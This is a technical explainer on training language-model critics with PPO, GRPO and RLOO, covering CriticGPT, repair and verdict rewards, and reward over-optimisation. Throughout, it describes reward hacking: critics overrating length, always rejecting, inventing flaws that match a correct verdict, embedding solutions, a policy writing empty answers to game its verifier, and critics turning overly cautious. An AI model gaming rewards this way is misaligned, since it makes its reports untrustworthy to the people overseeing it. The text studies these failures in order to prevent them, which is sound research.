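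Judging by the text lengths McAleese and colleagues report, their training data contained roughly 13,000 question-answer pairs and 45,000 model-written critiques. They trained the reward model on all of their critique comparisons, plus as many of ChatGPT's ordinary comparisons as their available compute allowed. During PPO, they trained CriticGPT only on requests for critiques from the same dataset. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same checkpoint, but CriticGPT received less training.

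### Searching for a fuller critique

After PPO, the critic's comments were more often right, but it made fewer of them, and on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT's. The team attributes this partly to the smaller amount of training. To get longer critiques without retraining, they added Force Sampling Beam Search, a search method that reuses the reward model.

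A CriticGPT critique is a series of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search works as follows:

1. Add the characters that open a quotation, so that the model has to pick a passage and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score all four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending from each of the two, along with any closing paragraph that quotes nothing. Open another quotation and sample four continuations of each.
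4. Repeat until there have been four rounds of sampling.
5. From all the critiques produced in all rounds, choose the one with the highest value of $R_\psi + \lambda m$, where $m$ is the number of quoted passages.

The first round starts from one critique and gives four candidates. The other three rounds each start from two critiques and give eight. In total,

$$4 \times [2 \times 3 + 1] = 28.$$

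A larger bonus $\lambda$ makes the search favor critiques with more comments. Suppose one candidate has three comments and a reward of 1.5, and another has five comments and a reward of 1.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.8 to 1.5. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the longer one does, 2.5 to 2.4. OpenAI tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages, and used the one that averaged four as the default. A developer can change the setting at any time, which is useful because nobody knew which balance would help human raters most. The search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's.

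### What CriticGPT achieved

These were the results in 2024 on natural bugs:

| Comparison | Preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT over contractors | 62.8% |
| Contractors with CriticGPT over contractors alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that, for code with planted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors who wrote the human critiques spent a median of about 50 minutes on each and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the human critiques did worse mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments, and also because they often didn't know the Python libraries involved. The paper attributes CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

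Larger models miss fewer planted bugs even without training as critics. By extending that trend, the researchers estimated that a model without critic training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT running without its search. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had mostly trained on.

One test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. The version of CriticGPT without search criticised a large number of them, and when it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

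The 24% figure covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and a contractor who sees a confident critique may accept a false claim, so the gap between 24% and 6% isn't purely the effect of reading a critique. In the other 76% of flagged answers, the contractor confirmed no serious problem. The critic is still a useful filter for finding bad training data, but a person has to check what it flags.

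False alarms remained common in code too. CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique deleted many of its comments. The resulting critiques had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's alone and covered more real problems than critiques contractors wrote without help.

The programs were also short, averaging between 300 and 400 tokens, with no other files to consult. The study did not cover bugs that spread across many lines. OpenAI has since built a code reviewer that works on whole repositories.

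In one experiment, critiques made no significant difference to how well contractors picked the correct solution to a hard competition problem. The contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose without running any code. The critiques came from an early GPT-4-sized critic, without the search. The team had needed many samples to get a correct solution to problems this hard, so it isn't surprising that a single critique often missed the bug in the failing solution.

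### Preference data without people

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so some developers have models make them. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* describes one such method, MultiCritique. Four models, including GPT-4, criticise the same answer, and GPT-4 then grades every flaw they report. Each mistaken or poorly explained point gets a penalty that depends on the type of mistake, and these penalties are summed for each critique. GPT-4 also merges the sound points into one critique, which has a penalty of zero. Two critiques form a preference pair if their total penalties differ by more than 5.

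GPT-4's grades contain errors, so the researchers check each pair by using its critiques to revise the answer. Four small models each revise the answer eight times with each critique, giving 32 revisions per critique. An existing reward model scores the revisions, except on math questions, where a program checks the final answer. The researchers keep a pair only if the preferred critique leads to better revisions on average, which left 19,700 pairs.

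To train the reward model, they multiply the usual loss by a factor that shrinks when the model already ranks a pair correctly:

$$-\Big(1 - 2\max\big(0,\, P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)^2 \log P,$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of the correct preference. In the earlier example with $P = 0.69$, the factor cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.14. At $P = 0.95$ it removes 99% of the loss, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model finds difficult.

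They then trained a 7-billion-parameter critic with PPO:

| Measure | After fine-tuning | After PPO | After PPO, without the revision check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique quality (1–10, graded by GPT-4) | 5.71 | 6.07 | 4.84 |
| Quality of revised answers (1–10, graded by GPT-4) | 5.78 | 6.33 | 5.99 |
| Revised maths and code answers that are correct | 19.33% | 19.26% | 18.79% |

Without the revision check, PPO produced worse critiques than fine-tuning alone. Bad preference data can do more harm in this stage than in imitation, because PPO trains the critic to produce whatever the reward model overvalues.

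The results in the first two rows are less convincing because GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the results. PPO brought no improvement in the third row, the only one where a program checked the results. The researchers attribute this to instability in evaluating revisions, but it could also mean that the critic learned to write critiques that GPT-4 rates highly. Still, the data cost about 29 cents per example, compared with about 8 dollars for one human-written critique.

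A more recent project shows how closely a critic follows the details of its reward. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find weaknesses in AI research papers, using GRPO in place of PPO. Instead of one overall score, the reward combines three judgments. One reward model checks whether each criticism rests on true premises, and another checks whether it threatens a main claim of the paper. A third model counts how many known good criticisms the review includes. The team removed each part in turn:

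| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Without the check on premises | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Without the check on importance | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Without the count of known criticisms | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |

The critic learned to make a few safe points when it wasn't rewarded for coverage, much as CriticGPT had become cautious. Without a check on the premises, most of its criticisms were unsound or unimportant, and even using a weaker model for the check lowered precision by 27 points.

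The full version scored 6 points higher than Claude Opus 5, a far larger model. GPT-5.4 graded both the criticisms used in training and this test, but the lead grew to 11 points when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the test instead. The human evidence is thin. Experts preferred the small model's review to another large model's for five of seven papers.

### Optimising the reward too far

A reward model only estimates what people want, and its mistakes matter more as training goes on. At first, the critic raises its score by writing better critiques. Later, it increasingly does so by writing critiques that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

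Measuring this with people would take a huge number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a policy against those, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

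$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d)$$

for PPO, and

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d)$$

for picking the best of $n$ samples. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta' - 1}$ and $d = \alpha/(2\beta')$. Beyond these points, further optimisation makes the outputs worse.

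The second formula is relevant to CriticGPT's search, which also selects for a high reward. Choosing the best of 28 independent samples gives a KL divergence of $\ln 28 - 27/28$, or about 2.4. This is only a rough estimate for the search, because the search discards candidates in every round. The divergence from the search comes on top of the divergence from PPO.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* found the same pattern with real raters. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation eventually made the reward model's scores negatively correlated with human preferences. The reward model also favoured length too heavily. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the shorter version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. A reward model for critiques could similarly overrate extra comments.

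More recent systems have the problem too. One run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used lists of written criteria to reward medical answers. The true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the training score climbed to 72%.

The KL penalty, the obvious defence, may not help much more than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that a larger penalty slowed the drift from the starting model but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance.

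Extra comparisons bring slowly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that $M$ comparisons can support when the policy may drift by a KL divergence of at most $K$. Apart from constants, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Letting the policy drift much further than $\log M$ therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, which allows a quarter more drift but only about 12% more improvement. The derivation makes the big simplification of treating the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, but the formula closely fitted the paper's experiments with real language models.

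It may be better to spend the money on comparisons of the critic's latest outputs. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), updating the reward model during training worked better than any setting of the KL penalty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a model to predict how closely a critique would match a human one. Its accuracy gradually fell as the critic changed, but stayed high when they kept updating it. Averaging several reward models also helps, although they may all share a blind spot (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

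None of these measures helps if the raters are wrong, because even a perfect model of their preferences would reward a false claim that they find convincing. Planting a bug gives raters one known error to check for, but a critique with five comments may contain four that are unrelated to it. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the critiques that human evaluators preferred didn't always lead to better revisions. A developer should therefore keep testing the critic during training on naturally occurring errors held out from the training data, and stop when it starts to miss more errors or invent more false ones, even if the reward is still rising.

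## Training on checkable outcomes with GRPO

When a maths problem has a known answer or a program has tests, software can check both the critic's verdict and the policy's revised answer. People then don't have to rate critiques, and there is no reward model for the critic to exploit. Most developers train on these rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several critiques of the same answer and scores each one against the rest, so it needs no value network.

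### How GRPO compares critiques

One round of training works like this:

1. Take a question $x$ and the policy's answer $y$.
2. Have the critic write a group of $G$ critiques, $c_1, \dots, c_G$.
3. Give each critique a reward $r_i$.
4. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation.
5. Make the critiques with positive results more probable and the others less probable.

The result of the fourth step is the critique's advantage:

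$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The critic writes four critiques of the interval-merging function with the planted bug, and the policy revises the function after reading each one. The critique that points to the shortened interval leads to working code. Of the other three, one approves the function, one asks for comments and one objects to a variable name, and the bug remains in all three cases. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful critique gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and the others get −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58 each.

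Every token in a critique shares its advantage. If the successful critique also contains a false remark about efficiency, that remark becomes more probable too. GRPO then applies the same clipping as PPO:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|c_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

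Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$ of critique $i$. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward. Dividing by the length $|c_i|$ penalizes each token of a bad 600-token critique half as much as each token of an equally bad 300-token one. Some developers leave that division out.

### Which answers to train on

If all four critiques fail or all four succeed, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The critic then learns nothing from the group, apart from the effect of the KL penalty, even though the developer used compute to sample all four.

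For rewards of 0 or 1, suppose a share $p$ of the group succeeds. A successful critique then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and the positive advantages add up to

$$pG\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = G\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives the same factor, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, from the full GRPO objective. The factor is largest when half the group succeeds. With one success in a group of eight, it is still about two-thirds of its maximum, so the bigger problem with hard cases is that most groups have no successes.

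| Chance that a single critique succeeds | Chance that a group of eight has both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |

The difficulty that matters is how hard an answer is for the critic to judge. A policy may solve a question half the time while its wrong answers contain an error so obvious that every critique catches it. The most direct test is to sample a few critiques of each answer and drop the answers whose critiques all earn the same reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) applies a similar rule when training a model on maths problems, keeping only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. For RefCritic, Tang, Xiang and colleagues filtered by question, which takes less compute but is less exact. They dropped questions that the policy got right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight, then kept at most one right and one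 wrong answer to each remaining question. Both kinds of selection go out of date as the critic improves.

Equal rewards are also a reason to fine-tune the critic first. If a model not yet trained to critique never writes a useful critique, all its attempts earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found it difficult to improve a base model's verdicts by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on written critiques.

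### The verdict reward

Let $s(y)$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $v(c)$ be 1 if the critique approves the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The verdict reward is

$$r_{\text{verdict}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(c) = s(y), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This reward takes almost no work to compute, since the developer checks the answer $y$ once and then reads only the last line of each critique. But a critic can easily earn it without using the answer. If 80% of the answers are wrong, a critic that always outputs "incorrect" gets an average reward of 0.8.

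A critic that gives the same verdict on everything may not recover, because all the critiques in any group get the same reward and the advantages are zero. *RL Tango* (2025) trained a verifier alongside the model whose answers it judged. Early in training most of the answers were wrong, and the verifier quickly collapsed into rejecting all of them. Yang, Guo and colleagues saw the same collapse in their maths verifier.

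A critic trained on unbalanced data can earn a high reward by always giving the more common verdict. Yang, Guo and colleagues fixed this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which cuts the average reward for a constant verdict to 0.5. *CoVerRL* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same balance. *RL Tango* kept the unbalanced data and multiplied the advantages by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers of each kind. If 80% of the answers are wrong, each right answer counts twice as much as each wrong one, and the wrong answers together have twice the total weight of the right ones instead of four times.

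Balancing doesn't help if the policy controls which answers the critic judges. A model trained both to answer and to judge can earn rewards for correct verdicts by writing empty answers, which are easy to reject. *$V_1$* (2026), whose verifier compares answers in pairs, prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct answer.

Nor does the verdict reward check the reasoning. When a guess happens to be right, GRPO reinforces whatever the critic wrote before it.

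### The repair reward

The repair reward measures whether the critique was useful. The policy reads it and writes a new answer $y'$, and

$$r_{\text{repair}} = s(y'), \qquad y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, c).$$

A vague or mistaken critique usually gets a lower reward than a precise one, and approving a wrong answer usually gets no reward. Scoring each critique requires an extra answer from the policy, plus a run of the tests if the answer is a program.

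The reward also depends on chance in the policy's repair. Suppose one critique leads to a correct repair 30% of the time and another 10% of the time. The table gives the chance that the rewards rank the two critiques correctly, assuming the repairs are independent.

| Repairs per critique | Better critique scores higher | Tie | Worse critique scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 66% | 7% |
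| 8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |

In the interval example, the three losing critiques were clearly worse than the winning one. But if the critic had written the same mediocre critique four times and the policy had happened to fix the bug once, the advantages would still have been 1.73 and −0.58. Such errors average out over many groups, but slowly. Tang, Xiang and colleagues used eight repairs per critique. With 128 answers per step and eight critiques per answer, that came to as many as 8,192 repairs in each step that used the repair reward. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* uses five repairs per critique and acknowledges that this may be too few.

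A critic can earn the repair reward without diagnosing anything in two main ways. It can solve the problem itself and put the solution in the critique. Xie and colleagues told their critic not to do this, and Tang, Xiang and colleagues removed such critiques from the fine-tuning data, but neither team's reward penalized it. The critic can also write something vague and earn the reward when the policy finds its own mistake on the second try. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique only if the repair is correct and the critique passes a check against written criteria.

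A developer can measure how much the second try itself contributes by having the policy answer again without a critique. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) did this for AI agents on two sets of tasks. At every phase of training, revising with the critic's feedback improved results substantially more than a fresh attempt did, so at least in that case the critiques helped.

### What the repair reward did for CTRL

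Xie and colleagues trained the second stage of CTRL on the repair reward alone. The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote four programs for each of the 18,820 problems, and the critic wrote eight critiques of each program. The policy revised the program once per critique, and the reward was 1 if the new version passed every test. One pass over the data therefore produced about 600,000 critiques and as many revised programs. Training ran for two passes, with a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) and a limit of 768 tokens per critique. The policy stayed fixed, and the critic's input never included test results.

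These are the results on CodeContests:

| Procedure | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| First program, no critique | 7.88% |
| One revision with the fine-tuned critic | 8.36% |
| One revision with the CTRL critic | 11.76% |
| Two revisions | 14.18% |
| Three revisions | 15.15% |
| Five revisions | 16.24% |
| Five revisions with an untrained critic | 9.21% |

CTRL's critic was trained only on single revisions, so its gains from further rounds are a good sign. Each round can fix a mistake, but it can also break a working program. The untrained critic lost much of its gains this way. After five rounds, it had turned 2.42% of all programs from working to broken, compared with 0.85% for CTRL.

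Most of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from breaking fewer working programs. One revision with the CTRL critic solved 3.4 points more than one with the fine-tuned critic. About 2.2 of those points came from breaking fewer programs, and only 1.2 from extra repairs. The reason may be that GRPO learns from differences in outcome within a group, and working programs produced such differences more often. The fine-tuned critic led the policy to fix only 3.8% of failing programs. If the training programs were about as hard to fix, at least 73% of groups on failing programs would have contained no successful repair. The same critic led the policy to break 38% of working programs, so groups on working programs would often have contained both outcomes.

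The benefits were uneven outside CodeContests. One revision raised the policy's score from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.8% on the easier MBPP+. The critic also helped a stronger policy, GPT-4o, whose score on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision and to 25.5% after five. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder (35.4%) than with CTRL's (33.4%).

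Training also changed the advice. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, programs revised using CTRL's critiques scored 0.31 against the originals, compared with 0.48 when the untrained model criticised its own work. CTRL evidently recommended a different approach more often. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of its revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the first attempts.

### Three repair rewards and two bad habits

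CTRL's reward depended entirely on the revised program. Xi and colleagues, who developed Critique-RL, tested whether rewards of this type are enough to make a good critic. They used grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the starting point for both policy and critic. They compared three rewards:

$$r_{\text{refine}} = s(y'), \qquad r_\Delta = s(y') - s(y),$$

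$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong and } y' \text{ is right}, \\ 0.2 & \text{if } y \text{ and } y' \text{ are both right}, \\ 0 & \text{if } y' \text{ is wrong}. \end{cases}$$

The first is the plain repair reward. The second reward counts only the change in correctness, and the third gives much more credit for fixing a wrong answer than for preserving a correct one.

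With $r_{\text{refine}}$ and $r_\Delta$, the policy spoiled fewer right answers as training went on, but it hardly got better at fixing wrong ones. The critic had become too cautious, and its critiques in effect led the policy to leave its answers alone. With $r_{\text{correction}}$, the critic was too aggressive, so the policy fixed more wrong answers but the share of right answers it spoiled did not fall much. Verdict accuracy followed the same pattern, with each reward improving the critic's verdicts on only one kind of answer.

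A small calculation shows how the rewards could produce these habits. Suppose the critic can't tell whether an answer is right, and 70% of such answers are. If it approves, the policy keeps the answer. If it rejects, the policy fixes a wrong answer 40% of the time and spoils a right one 30% of the time. With these made-up rates, the average rewards are:

| Reward | If the critic approves | If the critic rejects |
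|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{refine}}$ | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| $r_\Delta$ | 0 | −0.09 |
| $r_{\text{correction}}$ | 0.14 | 0.22 |

A critic that is unsure whether an answer is correct scores higher by approving it under the first two rewards and by rejecting it under the third. Approving is also the right choice for final accuracy as long as the critic can't tell, but the rewards do little to teach it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A critic that correctly spots a wrong answer gets nothing in the 60% of cases where the policy fails to fix it, while the verdict reward would credit it every time. Xi and colleagues also attribute the failure to rewards that target helpfulness and overlook the accuracy of verdicts.

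### RLOO, and why the choice of algorithm matters here

Critique-RL doesn't use GRPO. It uses REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which also works without a value network. As *Back to Basics* (2024) explains, RLOO compares each sample with the mean reward of the others in its group:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives advantages of 1, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.33. These have the same proportions as GRPO's 1.73 and −0.58, because leaving a sample out of its own average only multiplies the gap between its reward and the average by $G/(G-1)$. The main difference is that RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table compares the two methods for groups of eight.

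| Successes in the group | GRPO, success / failure | RLOO, success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 1.00 / −0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.57 / −0.57 |
| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.14 / −1.00 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives relatively more weight than RLOO to groups with a rare success or a rare failure. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions two other practical differences, where the KL penalty is applied and GRPO's use of clipping, and notes that a developer could combine RLOO's advantage estimates with clipping.

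The choice between GRPO and RLOO makes little difference for most rewards, but it matters for the three repair rewards. If every critique in a group concerns the same answer, as in CTRL, $s(y)$ is the same for the whole group. Subtracting the mean removes it, so $r_\Delta$ and $r_{\text{refine}}$ give identical advantages under either algorithm, which would explain why both made the critic cautious. Under GRPO, $r_{\text{correction}}$ would also give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches its rewards for a right answer, 0.2 and 0, to match 1 and 0. RLOO preserves the smaller scale. A developer who uses $r_{\text{correction}}$ with GRPO to get a bolder critic may therefore find that the 0.2 has no effect.

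### Verdicts first, then repairs

Xi and colleagues' remedy is to train in two stages. In the first, the fine-tuned critic learns only to judge:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{verdict}} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi)\right].$$

The second stage adds the repair reward but keeps the verdict reward, and its penalty ties the critic to the model from the first stage:

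$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{verdict}} - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{Stage I}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi)\right].$$

Each stage ran for 500 steps. On competition problems from MATH, the two measures moved as follows:

| Point in training | Verdict accuracy | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| After the verdict stage | 78.7% | 45.9% |
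| After the repair stage | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The verdict stage improved verdicts, as intended, but improved the final answers by less than two points. The final answers improved mostly in the repair stage, which also improved verdicts further. Running both stages again raised the figures to 86.5% and 51.0%.

The team then removed or replaced parts of the method. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice maths questions.

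| Version | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| No verdict stage | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| No repair stage | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Repair stage without the verdict reward and KL penalty | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Repair stage with $r_\Delta$ | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
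| Repair stage with $r_{\text{correction}}$ | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for keeping the verdict reward. Without that reward and the penalty, verdict accuracy in the repair stage fell below its level at the end of the first stage on both test sets, by 6.6 points on AQuA. The evidence for a separate verdict stage is weaker. Leaving that stage out lowered the result on MATH by one point, but the shortened version also seems to have had half as much training.

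The row for $r_\Delta$ can help estimate how much results vary by chance. If each group covered a single answer, $r_\Delta$ and $r_{\text{refine}}$ are the same reward in practice, and the differences between the two runs are due to chance. Those differences are 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA, which has only 254 test questions. Compared with this variation, none of the AQuA differences in accuracy after revision means much, though the MATH results and the drop in verdict accuracy are more reliable.

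The paper gives two values for $\beta_1$, the weight of the verdict reward in the second stage. The main text says 0.2 and the appendix says 0.9. The appendix reports that the results aren't sensitive to this setting, but the tests covered only values from 0.88 to 0.92.

Xi and colleagues checked whether the repair reward had encouraged empty critiques by collecting 600 critiques that had led to a successful correction. GPT-4o, given the reference solutions, rated 93.3% of them as high quality. This suggests that most successful critiques were sound, but the sample excluded critiques that didn't lead to a correction.

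They also adapted the method to news summaries, where there is no right answer. A reward model scored each summary from 1 to 10, and the critic received a higher reward the closer its own score was to the reward model's. The critic's average error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98, and summaries improved more when revised using its comments than when revised using an untrained critic's. But this brings back the reward model and the risk of over-optimisation.

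### Do the two rewards hold up elsewhere?

RefCritic followed the same order with GRPO. Its critics trained for 600 steps on the verdict reward, then for 300 steps on both. The repair reward applied only when the answer was wrong and the critic had said so, which means that a critic could not earn it by approving right answers. This table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-14B solved after one revision:

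| Training after fine-tuning | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5% | 21.4% | 54.3% |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because both versions had the same amount of training. The repair reward added one to two points on each test. The table doesn't show whether verdicts should come first, since the version with both rewards from the start appears to have run for fewer steps. Tang, Xiang and colleagues argue for that order mainly on grounds of efficiency, as 600 of the 900 steps needed no repairs.

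More surprisingly, the verdict reward alone accounts for more than half of the total gain over fine-tuning on all three tests, although it does not reward repairs. During reinforcement learning, this critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and the finished critic became much better at finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions, although it was trained without step labels. A critic with room to reason may learn to check the work because that is the most reliable way to get the verdict right. On a stronger policy, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the repair stage added little. It raised the score by 1.2 points on AIME 2025, lowered it by 0.7 on AIME 2024 and made no real difference on OlympiadBench.

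*ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm in posts with images, also combines the two. The critic gets one reward for scoring right answers high and wrong answers low, and another when its feedback leads a fixed policy to a better answer. Feedback that changes nothing counts as neutral, so the critic gets no reward for unnecessary advice.

The largest recent test, *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026), used only the verdict reward. It trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read the full record of a coding agent's work, up to 64,000 tokens long, and decide whether the agent had solved the task. Hu and Chong balanced successful and failed runs in the training data and tested the model on about 43,000 other runs.

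| Model | Accuracy | Successful runs recognised | Failed runs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

About 66% of the test runs were successful, so a model that approved every run would have matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning clearly improved accuracy, but nearly all of the gain came from rejecting fewer successful runs. The model still missed more than a third of the failures. Hu and Chong suggest that failures are harder to recognise because they are more varied and the signs are often subtle. On one of the three groups of tasks, the model's accuracy was 62%, below the 68% it would have scored by approving every run. Reinforcement learning took 533 hours on 128 chips, while fine-tuning took 15 hours on 128 chips of a somewhat different type.

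## Rewarding true critiques and keeping pace with the policy

Suppose a critic rejects the interval-merging function with the planted bug, claiming that the code crashes on an empty list. The verdict is right, but the explanation is false because the function handles an empty list correctly. The critic still earns the full verdict reward. It may also earn the repair reward if the policy rewrites the function in response and gets the endpoint right this time. GRPO then makes both the verdict and the false claim more likely.

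Most of this risk comes from correct rejections. A critic can approve a sound answer just by finding nothing wrong, but to reject a flawed one for the right reason, it has to find the flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both verdicts and explanations on 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics. A checking model compared each critique with experts' notes on the proof's errors. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but rejected only 55.1% for sound reasons, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. The average drop across 11 models was 12.3 points. The problem may be worse for weak critics. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers found that 30–75% of a weak judge's correct rejections lacked the work that would justify them.

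A critic can also reject an answer over a real flaw that doesn't matter. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated something like a conventional omission or a notation choice as a serious error. A true critique therefore has to name a real problem that is serious enough to support the verdict.

### Checking the reported problems with a second model

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for competition proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems drawn from a pool of 17,503, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The critic had to list the problems it found and predict the score. If $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ the critic's, the first version of the reward was

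$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique has the required form and 0 otherwise. The team saw that a critic could earn all of this on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the problems. Their remedy, which they call meta-verification, takes three steps:

1. Experts read the first critic's critiques and score each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported problems exist and justify the predicted score.
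2. A second model learns to predict those scores through reinforcement learning.
3. The critic trains again, with the second model's score $R_{\text{meta}}$ as an extra factor:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

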